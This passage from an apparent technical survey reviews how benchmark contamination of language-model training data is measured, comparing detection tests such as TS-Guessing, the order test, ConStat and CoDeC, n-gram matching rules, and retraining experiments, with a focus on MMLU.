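The idea of a semantic duplicate is hardest to apply to tests of factual knowledge, and none of the study's four benchmarks is one. For example, one MMLU question asks what type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich. Yang and colleagues count it as contaminated because their FLAN data contains a short description of the sandwich, including its corned beef, followed by almost the same question.

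One can object that the model has simply learned a fact. MMLU is supposed to measure what a model has learned in training, and nobody can know what is in a Reuben sandwich without having come across the information. The definition that Spiesberger and colleagues use for reasoning tasks would seem to cover every article on the sandwich if learning the text is enough to answer the question. A developer who removed all such texts would delete the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test. The objection is weaker for MuSR or ZebraLogic, where the model is supposed to work out the answer from the information in the puzzle.

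The experiments with rewritten test sets show the limits of this defence. Llama 2 13B gained 31 points on MMLU after training on paraphrases of the test, but it surely did not improve as much at law, medicine and history in general. MMLU's questions are a sample of each subject, and the score is informative only if the model is about as accurate on the sampled facts as on the others. Training on an encyclopedia doesn't bias the sample, because an encyclopedia covers tested and untested facts alike, while a rewritten copy of the test covers only the tested ones. For knowledge benchmarks, it therefore matters more whether training data favours the tested facts than whether it contains them, and a count of semantic duplicates doesn't measure whether the data favours them.

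Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a related objection to their project, which is that developers may want to train on every common task, and that a model that has practised what its users need is useful even if it generalises poorly. They accept this aim as legitimate but argue that developers who do this should say so, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence of how a model handles problems unlike those it was trained on.

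## Estimates for MMLU made without the training data

Finding benchmark text on a web page doesn't show that a particular model was trained on that page. When the training data is secret, outsiders can also test the model itself for signs that it was trained on a benchmark. Some of these tests need only the model's answers, while others need the probabilities it assigns to a text, which many commercial models don't provide.

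Tests of a model count the items on which it does something that researchers consider unlikely without earlier exposure. The results often look like the contamination rates from a corpus search, which counts the items whose text is in the training data. The two counts can differ because a model can forget an item it has seen or guess the right response to one it hasn't.

### Restoring a hidden answer option

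Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, devised a test called Testset Slot Guessing, or TS-Guessing. They gave the model an MMLU question with its correct answer and two of its three wrong options, and asked it to fill in the missing wrong option without copying the other options. They hid a wrong option because a model could fill in the correct answer just by knowing it. A wrong option could be almost anything, so a model that restores its exact wording may well have seen the item.

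The researchers first removed items with options that are easy to infer, such as "true" and "false" or mathematical symbols. They also removed items with two similarly worded options, which they defined as options with a ROUGE-L score above 0.65. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

The next table gives the share of the remaining items for which each model restored the hidden option exactly. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

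| Benchmark | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52% | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | 12% | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| Winogrande | 9% | 12% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenBookQA | 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PIQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's text credits ChatGPT with 57% in several places, but its table and abstract give 52%.

The length of the answer options explains part of the difference between benchmarks. Many MMLU options are only a few words long, while HellaSwag's endings and PIQA's solutions are often whole sentences, which are much harder to reproduce exactly.

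A low rate can also mean that the model failed to follow the instructions. In Winogrande, both options are words from the sentence, so a model could copy the missing one, yet GPT-4 restored only 12% of the missing options. Deng and colleagues report that most of the other open models they tried gave the correct answer regardless of the instructions. A similar problem may explain Llama 2's 0% on MMLU, since Meta had found nearly complete matches in that model's training data for 11% of the questions.

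### Options that a model can guess

One example in Deng and colleagues' paper is a question about which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China, and ChatGPT filled in the missing wrong option, "Drug traffickers". Deng and colleagues argue that there are many possible wrong options, so an exact match is unlikely unless the model has seen the question. But drug traffickers are an obvious example, which a model could guess without having seen it. The filter compares only wording, so it would also keep a question with the options "spring", "summer", "autumn" and "winter", where any three are enough to infer the fourth.

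The researchers offer two replies to this objection. First, GPT-4 is much more capable than ChatGPT but did only slightly better, which suggests that the test doesn't depend much on reasoning. This is weak evidence, because both models may guess the easy options and fail on the rest. Second, after they trained ChatGPT on MMLU's test set, it restored nearly 100% of the options. This shows that the test responds to heavy exposure, but it doesn't show how often a model succeeds without any exposure.

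Both success rates matter for interpreting the 57%. Suppose a model has seen a share s of the items, restores a seen item with probability m, and guesses an unseen one with probability g. Then

share restored = s × m + (1 − s) × g

If the model restores 60% of the items it has seen and never guesses an unseen one correctly, a result of 57% means that it has seen 95% of the items. If it restores 90% of the seen items and correctly guesses 30% of the unseen ones, the same result means that it has seen 45%. Deng and colleagues' experiments don't determine either rate for ordinary training, so the 57% can't be converted into a contamination rate.

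Newly written questions give some idea of g. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the test to generated questions on machine learning and finance, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models restored a small percentage of the hidden options, so success doesn't always require exposure to the item. They did much better on three existing benchmarks, including the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro. Exposure would explain this gap, but so would wrong options that are easier to predict in the existing benchmarks.

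### The order test

Benchmarks usually circulate as files with the items in a fixed order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use this order to detect copies. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not favour it over any other. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the file into blocks of consecutive items.
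2. Calculate the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each block in the published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times, calculate the average for the shuffled versions, and subtract it from the first figure.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

The result is a p-value, the probability of finding a preference this strong for the published order if the model had never seen the file. The test doesn't estimate what share of the items leaked, so a p-value of 0.014 doesn't mean that 1.4% of them did.

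MMLU has a separate file for each of its 57 subjects, and in some files the order of the questions is probably not arbitrary. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 files that the test flagged for GPT-2 or BioMedLM. Neither model could have seen MMLU, because GPT-2 is older than the benchmark and BioMedLM was trained only on biomedical literature. For the other 43 files together, the p-value was 0.014 for Llama 2 7B, 0.011 for Mistral 7B and 0.362 for Pythia 1.4B.

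The first two values are below the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers treat them as a sign of mild contamination rather than proof, partly because they had used the test itself to select the files. The test detects only copies that keep the questions in their original order, so it would miss MMLU questions scattered over many websites.

### ConStat and inflated scores

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, call a model contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its results on similar questions would predict, whatever the cause. For MMLU, they had GPT-4 Turbo reword the original questions and write new ones of the same kind.

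The new questions may be easier or harder than the originals, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. ConStat therefore uses about 20 other models to fit a curve that converts a score on the new questions into an expected score on the originals. The estimated inflation is the actual score minus the expected one. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new questions, so its expected score on the originals is 37%. Its actual score is 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

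The paper gives these MMLU results for three models, based on the comparison with new questions:

| Model | MMLU score | Estimated inflation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.5% | 3.4 points | 0.058 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.0% | 1.9 points | 0.152 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction-tuned | 56.9% | 0.7 points | 0.329 |

None of these estimates is statistically significant. Dekoninck and colleagues also tested four more model families and three models from the top of a public leaderboard. They list every result with a p-value below 0.01. Many are for GSM8K, HellaSwag and the harder part of ARC, but none is for MMLU.

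The models may still have seen MMLU in training despite these results. Leaked questions may have had little effect on their scores, or may have raised the reference models' scores just as much. ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models, so it can't detect a gain they share with the models under test. A shared gain is a real possibility for MMLU, because most models are trained on similar web crawls.

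### CoDeC and the effect of another example

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test, CoDeC, whose score is a percentage that is particularly easy to mistake for a contamination rate. The test measures how much probability a model assigns to the text of an item, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. The score is the share of items for which the added example lowers the model's confidence. An example usually raises confidence on unfamiliar data because it shows the style and format. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall.

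Datasets from a model's training data mostly get CoDeC scores close to 100%, while datasets it has never seen score anywhere from 0% to about 60%, depending partly on how varied they are. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that the model has seen 40% of the items. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

They applied the test to more than 40 recent models and common benchmarks. Most scores were well below the warning level, though some models came close to it or stood out on particular benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, but the researchers regard this as a failure of the test. The model's training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text.

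CoDeC also responds to material related to the training data. After the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, the CoDeC score was high even for MMLU questions they had held back. CoDeC therefore measures familiarity with a type of question, which a model can also gain from practice questions outside the benchmark.

### Several tests on the same models

To find uncontaminated models for an experiment, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, screened 14 candidates with TS-Guessing, the order test and Min-K%. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, on the assumption that a model gives very low probabilities to fewer tokens in a text it has been trained on. They ran the tests on 1,000 MMLU questions from 20 subjects, along with TruthfulQA, GSM8K and the harder part of ARC.

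On MMLU, only TS-Guessing flagged a model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. Its average ROUGE-L score was 0.41, just above Sun and colleagues' threshold of 0.4. None of the other 13 models scored above 0.20, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 had scored 0.69 and 0.67 in the 2023 study. The Qwen2.5 3B result is doubtful because the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored only 0.20 and 0.19, and larger models would normally have memorised at least as much of MMLU as the small one.

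Each test found most models clean. Across all four benchmarks, the tests produced seven flags, and no two tests flagged the same model on the same benchmark.

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) compared five tests on larger models. The table shows the MMLU results for four of them and omits the fifth, Min-K%, because it has no established threshold.

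| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the original question among reworded versions | 68% | 29% | 47% |
| Picks the next question in the dataset (chance: 25%) | 24% | 21% | 23% |
| Completes the second half of an item, ten tries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order test, p-value | – | – | 0.69 |

Only the first test suggests that GPT-4 had seen MMLU. Samuel and colleagues warn that reworded questions often sound less natural, so a model may recognise the original by its fluency. *PaCoST* (2024), which uses a test based on a model's confidence in its answers, reports signs of contamination in at least one model for each of six benchmarks, including MMLU.

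### The March 2026 audit of MMLU

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, used three methods to study GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B. They report that 13.8% of MMLU questions are contaminated according to a web search and 72.5% according to TS-Guessing, and that accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points when they reworded the questions.

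The web search covered 513 questions, nine from each subject. The researchers flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams. The 66.7% rate for philosophy therefore represents six questions. The researchers calculated an "estimated performance gain" of four points by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, whereas the measure they cite, from Singh and colleagues, compares a model's actual scores.

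The 72.5% is an average over the six models and combines two tasks. A question counts if the model either restores at least half of the words in a hidden wrong option or fills in a word missing from the question. The models filled in the missing word 47.4% of the time, which accounts for much of the total. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with a chance rate of 0.002%, which assumes a random choice from the whole vocabulary. But language models learn to predict words from context, and they can often do so in text they have never seen. The study did not test the models on new questions for comparison.

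The closest equivalent to Deng and colleagues' figures is the rate at which models exactly restored a wrong option, which averaged 14.2%. GPT-4o's rate was 15.6%, compared with 57% for the older GPT-4. The prompts and the selection of items differed, so the lower rate doesn't show that GPT-4o had seen less of MMLU.

DeepSeek-R1's results look like a technical fault. It restored no option or word exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. It answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, barely above chance, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, answered 67.7%. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to a special form of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that their scoring program may have misread R1's long written reasoning as its answer.

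The experiment with changed wording used 100 other questions. GPT-4o rewrote each one twice, once as a plain paraphrase and once with indirect descriptions in place of names. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Indirect descriptions add a step to the problem, so some of the drop may not be due to memorization. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases. The study's breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% for the originals, which would make the drop to the indirect versions 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

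Reddy and Karmakar write that all three methods rank the subject areas in the same order, with science and technology first, then professional subjects, social sciences and humanities, but only the web search and TS-Guessing do. One more flagged question in the social sciences would have changed the web ranking. In the wording experiment, accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and the experiment included no social science questions. The study compares only subject areas, so it doesn't show whether the questions found on the web are the ones whose options the models restored.

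### Checks against known training data

Researchers have also tried these tests on models whose training data they knew or had deliberately contaminated.

| Test | Known case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order test | 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on ten test sets, each included 1 to 100 times | Detected all seven sets with at least ten copies and none of the three with one copy |
| ConStat | 61 models trained on benchmark items or paraphrases of them | Detected 98.4% with new questions |
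| CoDeC | 13 models with public training data | Separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly |
| Five tests compared by Samuel and colleagues | Llama 2 70B trained on benchmark items with worked reasoning added to the answers | None detected the contamination reliably |

In ConStat's check, Dekoninck and colleagues compared models' scores on the original questions with their scores on reworded ones. This detected 89.1% of the models trained on the original wording but generally missed models trained on paraphrases, because those models did just as well on the reworded questions. The only competing method that didn't need clean items for calibration detected 16.4% of the 61 models.

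CoDeC achieved its near-perfect result by distinguishing large training collections, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, from unseen datasets that included many benchmarks. This is easier than finding a leaked benchmark. Zawalski and colleagues also trained models on individual benchmarks, which raised the scores above 90%, but this concentrated training leaves a much stronger trace than a few copies of a benchmark among trillions of tokens.

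The order test is the only one of these that its developers checked at such low levels of exposure. In a further experiment, Oren and colleagues detected some test sets that appeared two or four times in the training data, but could not reliably detect a single copy. They cite earlier research that found a single copy barely affected a model's score. The leaks that the test misses may therefore be mainly ones with little effect on scores, but a corpus search would count every item in them.

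## Tests of several matching rules on one corpus

Most published contamination rates differ in both the corpus and the matching rule, so it is hard to tell which explains a difference. A few studies have kept the corpus fixed and changed the rule. In the largest, from November 2024, Singh and colleagues compared four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models. The models were four versions of Meta's first LLaMA (here Llama 1), with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three of Pythia, with 1.4 to 12 billion. The researchers did the work at Meta and could search Llama 1's training data. Pythia was trained on the Pile.

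### Four scores for one overlap

Each rule gives a test item a score from 0 to 1 and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold. All four start from runs of tokens that the item shares with the corpus, but they measure the overlap differently.

The table shows this for the invented lighthouse item when a footnote number splits its passage into matching runs of eight and eleven words. Each word counts as one token, and the minimum match is eight tokens.

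| Rule | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of n-grams | 8-grams that match, out of all 8-grams in the item | 5 of 23, or 22% |
| Share of tokens | Tokens inside any matching run | 19 of 30, or 63% |
| Tokens with mismatches | The same, but a run can continue past a replaced token | 20 of 30, or 67% |
| Longest match | Tokens in the longest single run | 11 of 30, or 37% |

PaLM's developers used the first score and Llama 2's used the third. The second score with a threshold of zero is equivalent to the GPT-3 rule, because one match anywhere lifts the score above zero. Singh and colleagues introduced the fourth, which counts only one match so that many short matches in unrelated documents can't add up to a high score. The first two scores ignore case and punctuation, while the last two compare the texts unaltered.

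### How the study chose a threshold

Nobody has a list of the items a model has memorised, so the researchers compared the rules by estimated performance gain (the overall score minus the clean score). In their view, a useful rule identifies the items on which earlier exposure gave the model an unfair advantage, so a better rule should yield a larger gain.

For every combination of rule, benchmark and model, they tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest z-score:

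z = estimated gain ÷ (σ ÷ √N)

N is the number of clean items, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the whole benchmark. Dividing by the standard error, σ ÷ √N, makes it harder for a threshold to be chosen merely because it leaves a handful of unusually hard clean items. For example, if a model scores 60% on MMLU and a rule flags half of the questions, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and a gain of two points has a z-score of 3.4. On HumanEval, where flagging half would leave 82 problems, the same gain has a z-score of 0.4.

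### Match length, mismatches and repeats

Reducing the minimum match length from ten tokens to eight doubled the share of PIQA items that matched Llama 1's training data, from 33.8% to 67.9%. The paper's text also gives upper limits of 10%, 20% and 40% for runs of 10, 13 and 20 tokens. These percentages must be in reverse order, because every item with a 20-token match also has a 10-token match.

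When matches had to be longer than eight tokens, the largest estimated gain from contamination on PIQA for the 65-billion-parameter model was about four points. The estimate rose when the researchers lowered the minimum to eight. They saw a similar pattern on almost all the benchmarks and concluded that a higher minimum misses contaminated items that affect scores.

Allowing mismatches made little difference. Singh and colleagues ranked each benchmark's items by the third score, first with no mismatches and then with up to five. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.978 to 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. The average score rose by at most 0.06 on any benchmark, though one MATH item's score rose by 0.54. They suspect the effect was small because the allowance doesn't cover added or missing tokens.

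The researchers also tried counting a match only if it occurred at least 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the corpus. They expected this to help because repeated text should be easier to memorise. But the higher minimums excluded items that contributed to the estimated gain, and they recommend counting even a single occurrence.

### Which rules found a gain

The next table uses the settings that worked best: a minimum of eight tokens, no mismatches and a single occurrence. It gives the number of models, out of seven, with a statistically significant gain under each rule. The last column gives the best thresholds for the Llama 1 models under the rule that worked best for each benchmark.

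| Benchmark | Share of n-grams | Share of tokens | Tokens with mismatches | Longest match | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.05–0.06 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.24–0.26 |
| PIQA | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.13 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0.13–0.23 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.10–0.11 |
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.08–0.09 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.10–0.12 |
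| MBPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.18–0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| COPA, SIQA, DeepMind contest problems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The longest-match rule found a gain in 54 cases, compared with 33 to 37 for the others, and was the only one to find any on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH. When no mismatches are allowed, the third rule differs from the second only in how it treats case and punctuation, but this difference changed the number of models with a gain on HumanEval from five to two.

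With the best rule and threshold for each benchmark, the researchers flagged on average more than half of the items in 8 of the 13 benchmarks on Llama 1's corpus, and about half or more in four benchmarks on the Pile. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gains were 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the Pythia models, they were mostly two to eight points.

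A high contamination rate did not always come with a performance gain. On COPA and SIQA, the rules flagged up to about half of the items with no significant effect on any model. The most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of some benchmarks on the Pile, but the Pythia models showed no gain on GSM8K, MBPP or MATH. Singh and colleagues treat such matches as false positives, but acknowledge that the Pythia models may have seen the items and been too weak to benefit.

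Larger models had larger gains in about half of the comparisons. But on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA, the smaller Llama 1 models gained more, perhaps because the larger ones already scored too well to improve much.

### MMLU and the 8% threshold

On MMLU, the gain was significant for all seven models under the longest-match rule, with an average z-score of 7.3. It was significant for only two or three models under each of the other rules, with average z-scores between 2.3 and 2.6.

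The threshold behind this result, 0.08, is very low. When a question and its correct answer together have fewer than 100 tokens, a single run of eight tokens (about six words) shared with the corpus is enough to flag the question, since 8 ÷ 99 is just above 0.08. The threshold makes a difference only for longer items. One with 400 tokens needs a matching run of at least 33 tokens.

*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of machine translation, uses the same score with a threshold of 70% and reports that about 10% of its test examples were in the training data. At that threshold, a 100-token text counts as contaminated only if it has a matching run of more than 70 tokens. A rate based on the longest match is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, and Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the threshold with the rate and the estimated gain.

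The estimated gain on MMLU also depends on the matching rule. Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of at least ten points for the 65-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues searched the web for nearly complete questions with their answers, and the same model scored 63.6% on clean questions and 65.3% on those they found. If a rule flags 60% of the questions, a gain of ten points requires a gap of about 17 points between flagged and clean questions (10 ÷ 0.6). Sharing a six-word phrase with a web page seems unlikely to help a model more than the presence of the whole question and its answer.

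### Does a larger gain mean a better rule?

Readers of a benchmark score want to know whether leaked items raised it, and they can't learn this from a high contamination rate alone. Judging matching rules by their effect on scores addresses that question, and Meta adopted this approach for Llama 3. However, the estimated gain comes from comparing different questions, and searching for the best threshold makes this problem worse.

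A model's score on the whole benchmark, A, is the same under every rule. The gain is A − C, where C is the score on the clean items, so searching for the largest gain selects the clean group that is hardest for the model. The z-score accounts for the size of the group, but a lower C still raises it.

This also affects what counts as a false positive. Singh and colleagues use that term for slightly matching items that reduce the estimated gain once the threshold is low enough to flag them. In GSM8K, for example, some items match only on fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of". But flagging these items raises C, and so reduces the gain, only if the model does worse on them than on the other clean items. The method therefore rejects some matches because the questions are hard, which need not have anything to do with whether they leaked.

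Chance is a smaller concern than a difference in difficulty, which can produce a z-score of any size. If ten independent thresholds each had a 2.5% probability of producing a spurious gain, the probability that at least one did would be 22%. The real risk is lower because neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same items. Chance might explain a weak result such as the average z-score of 2.3 on MBPP, but not the values above 12 on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard.

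The researchers found that the best threshold varied much less between models than between benchmarks. This makes their recommendations easier to apply, but it doesn't show whether models do better on matched items because they memorized them or because the items are easier. Models trained on the same corpus have the same matches, and easy questions tend to be easy for all of them. A better test would use items that match Llama 1's corpus but not the Pile, which Pythia was trained on. If Pythia also did better on those items, memory could not be the reason.

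On HellaSwag and PIQA, the researchers took the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, and they searched the corpus for the correct answer but not the wrong ones. This makes matches hard to interpret, because a correct answer that contains a common phrase is more likely both to match the corpus and to get a high probability from any language model, whether or not the item leaked. The researchers got a clearer signal when they counted only matches within the answer, and they question whether all the additional short matches are real contamination.

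They also discuss a GSM8K problem about assembling 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. Its longest match in the corpus is "cars and 73 motorcycles." The two larger Llama 1 models solve the problem and the two smaller ones don't. They take this as a sign that the match is meaningful, although they warn that single items are unreliable evidence. But the phrase doesn't give away the answer, and larger models often solve problems that smaller ones can't.

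Singh and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their method gives no useful signal when a rule flags almost all or almost none of a benchmark, and a search through unsuitable rules could favour those that pick out easy questions. The method also can't show that contamination is harmless, because it treats matches that have no effect as mistakes. They describe all their results as correlational and suggest removing the matching text and retraining the models.

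These limits weaken the study's claim that earlier reports underestimated the effect of contamination. The researchers also argue that the GPT-3 and PaLM rules were too strict, which may explain why OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion. That argument is plausible for short questions such as PIQA's, but it doesn't fit the GPT-3 rates above 90% for DROP and SQuAD2, neither of which is among the 13 benchmarks. None of the four scores distinguishes a passage from a question, so a leaked DROP passage would give most of the questions about it a high score.

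### Definitions as filters for training data

Jiang and colleagues used several definitions of contamination to filter a 3.3-billion-token sample of the Pile, then trained their 124-million-parameter model on what remained. They removed a document if any sentence in it met the definition. The table gives the share of documents removed under various settings. CNN/Daily Mail is a benchmark for summarising news articles.

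| Benchmark | Definition | Match length | Threshold | Documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Llama 2's | 6 | 70% | 76.4% |
| SQuAD | Llama 2's | 6 | 80% | 43.1% |
| SQuAD | PaLM's | 5 | 50% | 0.08% |
| MMLU | Llama 2's | 12 | 80% | 6.8% |
| MMLU | Llama 2's | 24 | 90% | 0.6% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Any shared n-gram | 9 | – | 3.5% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Any shared n-gram | 11 | – | 0.5% |

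For SQuAD, the highest share is almost a thousand times the lowest. The two definitions alone seem unlikely to produce such a gap. For example, if a 20-token sentence has one matching run of 14 tokens, 70% of its tokens match, and so do 63% of its 5-grams (10 of 16). Both Llama 2's definition with a 70% threshold and PaLM's with a 50% threshold would flag it. Differences in how the researchers implemented the two definitions may therefore account for part of the gap.

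Filtering had no consistent effect on the model's scores. In some cases, the model scored about the same even when Jiang and colleagues removed more than 30% of the tokens. They conclude that the definitions flag many documents that aren't contaminated. For MMLU, the experiment could hardly have shown a loss, because the model scored 22.9% without filtering, below the 25% expected from guessing.

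### Removing matches and training again

Two studies removed matching text from the training data of larger models. In one, DCLM-baseline's developers searched their corpus for pages containing an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options. For MMLU, they searched only for the question's last sentence, so that formatting differences would hide fewer copies. They deleted the matching strings and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining text.

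In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) started with 630 million documents from the same project. They removed the 0.13% of documents that shared a run of 13 words with an item from any of 12 benchmarks. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on three selections of documents, one random and two chosen for their resemblance to the benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Benchmark | Score before removal | Score after removal |
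|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DCLM-baseline | MMLU | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| 7B, DCLM-baseline | HellaSwag | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| 1.3B, random documents | Average of seven | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| 1.3B, selected by word frequency | Average of seven | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| 1.3B, selected by n-gram frequency | Average of seven | 59.4 | 59.9 |

Four of the five scores rose slightly after the removal, and the fifth fell by 0.2 points. Differences this small are probably ordinary variation between training runs, and they are not evidence that the removed text had raised the scores.

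DCLM-baseline's developers also sorted the items of many benchmarks by Llama 2's cut-offs, using matches of at least 10 tokens. A large share of SQuAD and BoolQ items were "dirty", meaning that at least 80% of their tokens were matched. Yet the model did slightly better on the remaining items than on each benchmark as a whole, which would be expected if the matches were mostly passages.

On HellaSwag, however, the model scored noticeably higher on the whole benchmark than on the "clean" items, those with less than 20% matched tokens. By Singh and colleagues' criterion, this gap would indicate harmful contamination. But the HellaSwag score didn't fall when the developers removed the matching text and retrained the model, which suggests that the clean items were harder.

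However, the removal may have missed partial copies of HellaSwag items, which *Infini-gram mini* found in the same corpus. Kim and colleagues' filter also kept matches shorter than 13 words, and Singh and colleagues attribute part of the gain to such matches.

Kim and colleagues also applied the 13-word rule to samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. It flagged 3.1% of BoolQ items in both DCLM and C4, 5.4% in OpenWebText, and 11.3% in FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value. For MMLU, the rates ranged from 0.4% in C4 to 1.4% in FineWeb-Edu. The rule was the same throughout, so these differences come from the data. The researchers attribute FineWeb-Edu's higher rates to encyclopedic text. The rates apply only to the samples. A million documents are less than 0.2% of the 630 million from DCLM, and a search of all of them would probably flag many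 more items.

These experiments suggest that scattered matches in web text do little to raise the scores of models this size. The result doesn't extend to whole benchmark items formatted as training examples. When Olmo 3's developers removed such items from the midtraining data, the DROP and SQuAD scores fell substantially.

### Adding test items on purpose

Researchers can also add test items to the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without them, which again rules out differences in difficulty.

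In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with SQuAD, adding the complete items to the training data raised the model's F1 score by 2.4 points, while adding only the passages raised it by 0.7 points. This is some evidence that input-only contamination has an effect, although the effect was small and the model very weak. As more copies were added, scores on several benchmarks rose at first but began to fall at around ten copies, and with 20 copies some were lower than without contamination.

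Later experiments found a more regular relationship. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that MATH scores rose with model size and with the number of copies of the MATH test set in the training data. Fresh training text weakened the effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats an experiment by Bordt and colleagues and also reports a larger effect with more copies. With 144 copies, the effect was still significant after long further training on other text.

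The smallest number of copies also appeared to have a significant effect in that study, while intermediate numbers did not. The paper suggests that systematic differences between the groups of questions, rather than contamination, explain this result. If such differences can arise between groups that researchers assemble for an experiment, they are at least as likely to arise between groups that an n-gram search produces.

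A few copies of a test set may have a delayed effect on scores. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), five copies of the test set caused no consistent rise in the scores of pretrained models. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score jumped when it was trained on the test items, then fell back to the clean model's level as training continued. After post-training, the further training that prepares a model for particular tasks, the contaminated models sometimes regained an advantage, which reached 4% for the smallest model. Singh and colleagues tested only pretrained models, so their estimates may not apply to the post-trained versions that people use.

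These results make it doubtful that memorisation explains a ten-point gain on MMLU, given that a single eight-token match is enough to flag most short questions. Memorisation could still be the explanation, because the largest Llama 1 model is much bigger than the models in these experiments and could have memorised more.

*Hubble* (2025) provides pairs of models for more such comparisons. One model in each pair was trained on an ordinary corpus, and the other on the same corpus with added test items from MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, Winogrande and PopQA, a set of factual questions. The number of copies per item varies, up to 256. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) uses these pairs to test methods for correcting inflated scores. Its simulated test sets have 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and the clean model's score is treated as the true score.

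Developers normally have only the contaminated model, so the study considers adding a separate set of test items to the training data. Developers would know which of these items the model had seen and how often, and could use its results on them to estimate how much exposure had raised its other scores.

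## The same benchmark under different methods

Published contamination rates range from 0% to 96% for BoolQ and from 0% to 99.4% for DROP. The table below gives the main figures for six benchmarks. Where a cell lists several corpora, parts or thresholds, the rates appear in the same order. "January crawl" means Common Crawl's January 2025 crawl.

| Benchmark | Corpus | Part checked | Rule | Threshold | Rate |
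|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2 | GPT-3's; FLAN's; GLaM's | Whole item | Run of 13 words | One run | 93.8%; 99.1%; 94.6% |
| SQuAD2 | FLAN's | Question and answer | Run of 13 words | A match in both | 0.04% |
| SQuAD | The Pile; DCLM-baseline; January crawl | Passage | 50-character strings | 80% | 2.8%; 40.1%; 2.7% |
| SQuAD | Llama 3's | Whole item | Runs of 8 tokens | Unpublished | 0% |
| DROP | GPT-3's; FLAN's; GLaM's | Whole item | Run of 13 words | One run | 93.3%; 99.4%; 98.2% |
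| DROP | FLAN's | Question and answer | Run of 13 words | A match in both | 0% |
| DROP | GPT-4's | Question, passage or similar | Three random 50-character strings | One string | About 21% |
| MMLU | GPT-4's | Question | Three random 50-character strings | One string | About 0.6% |
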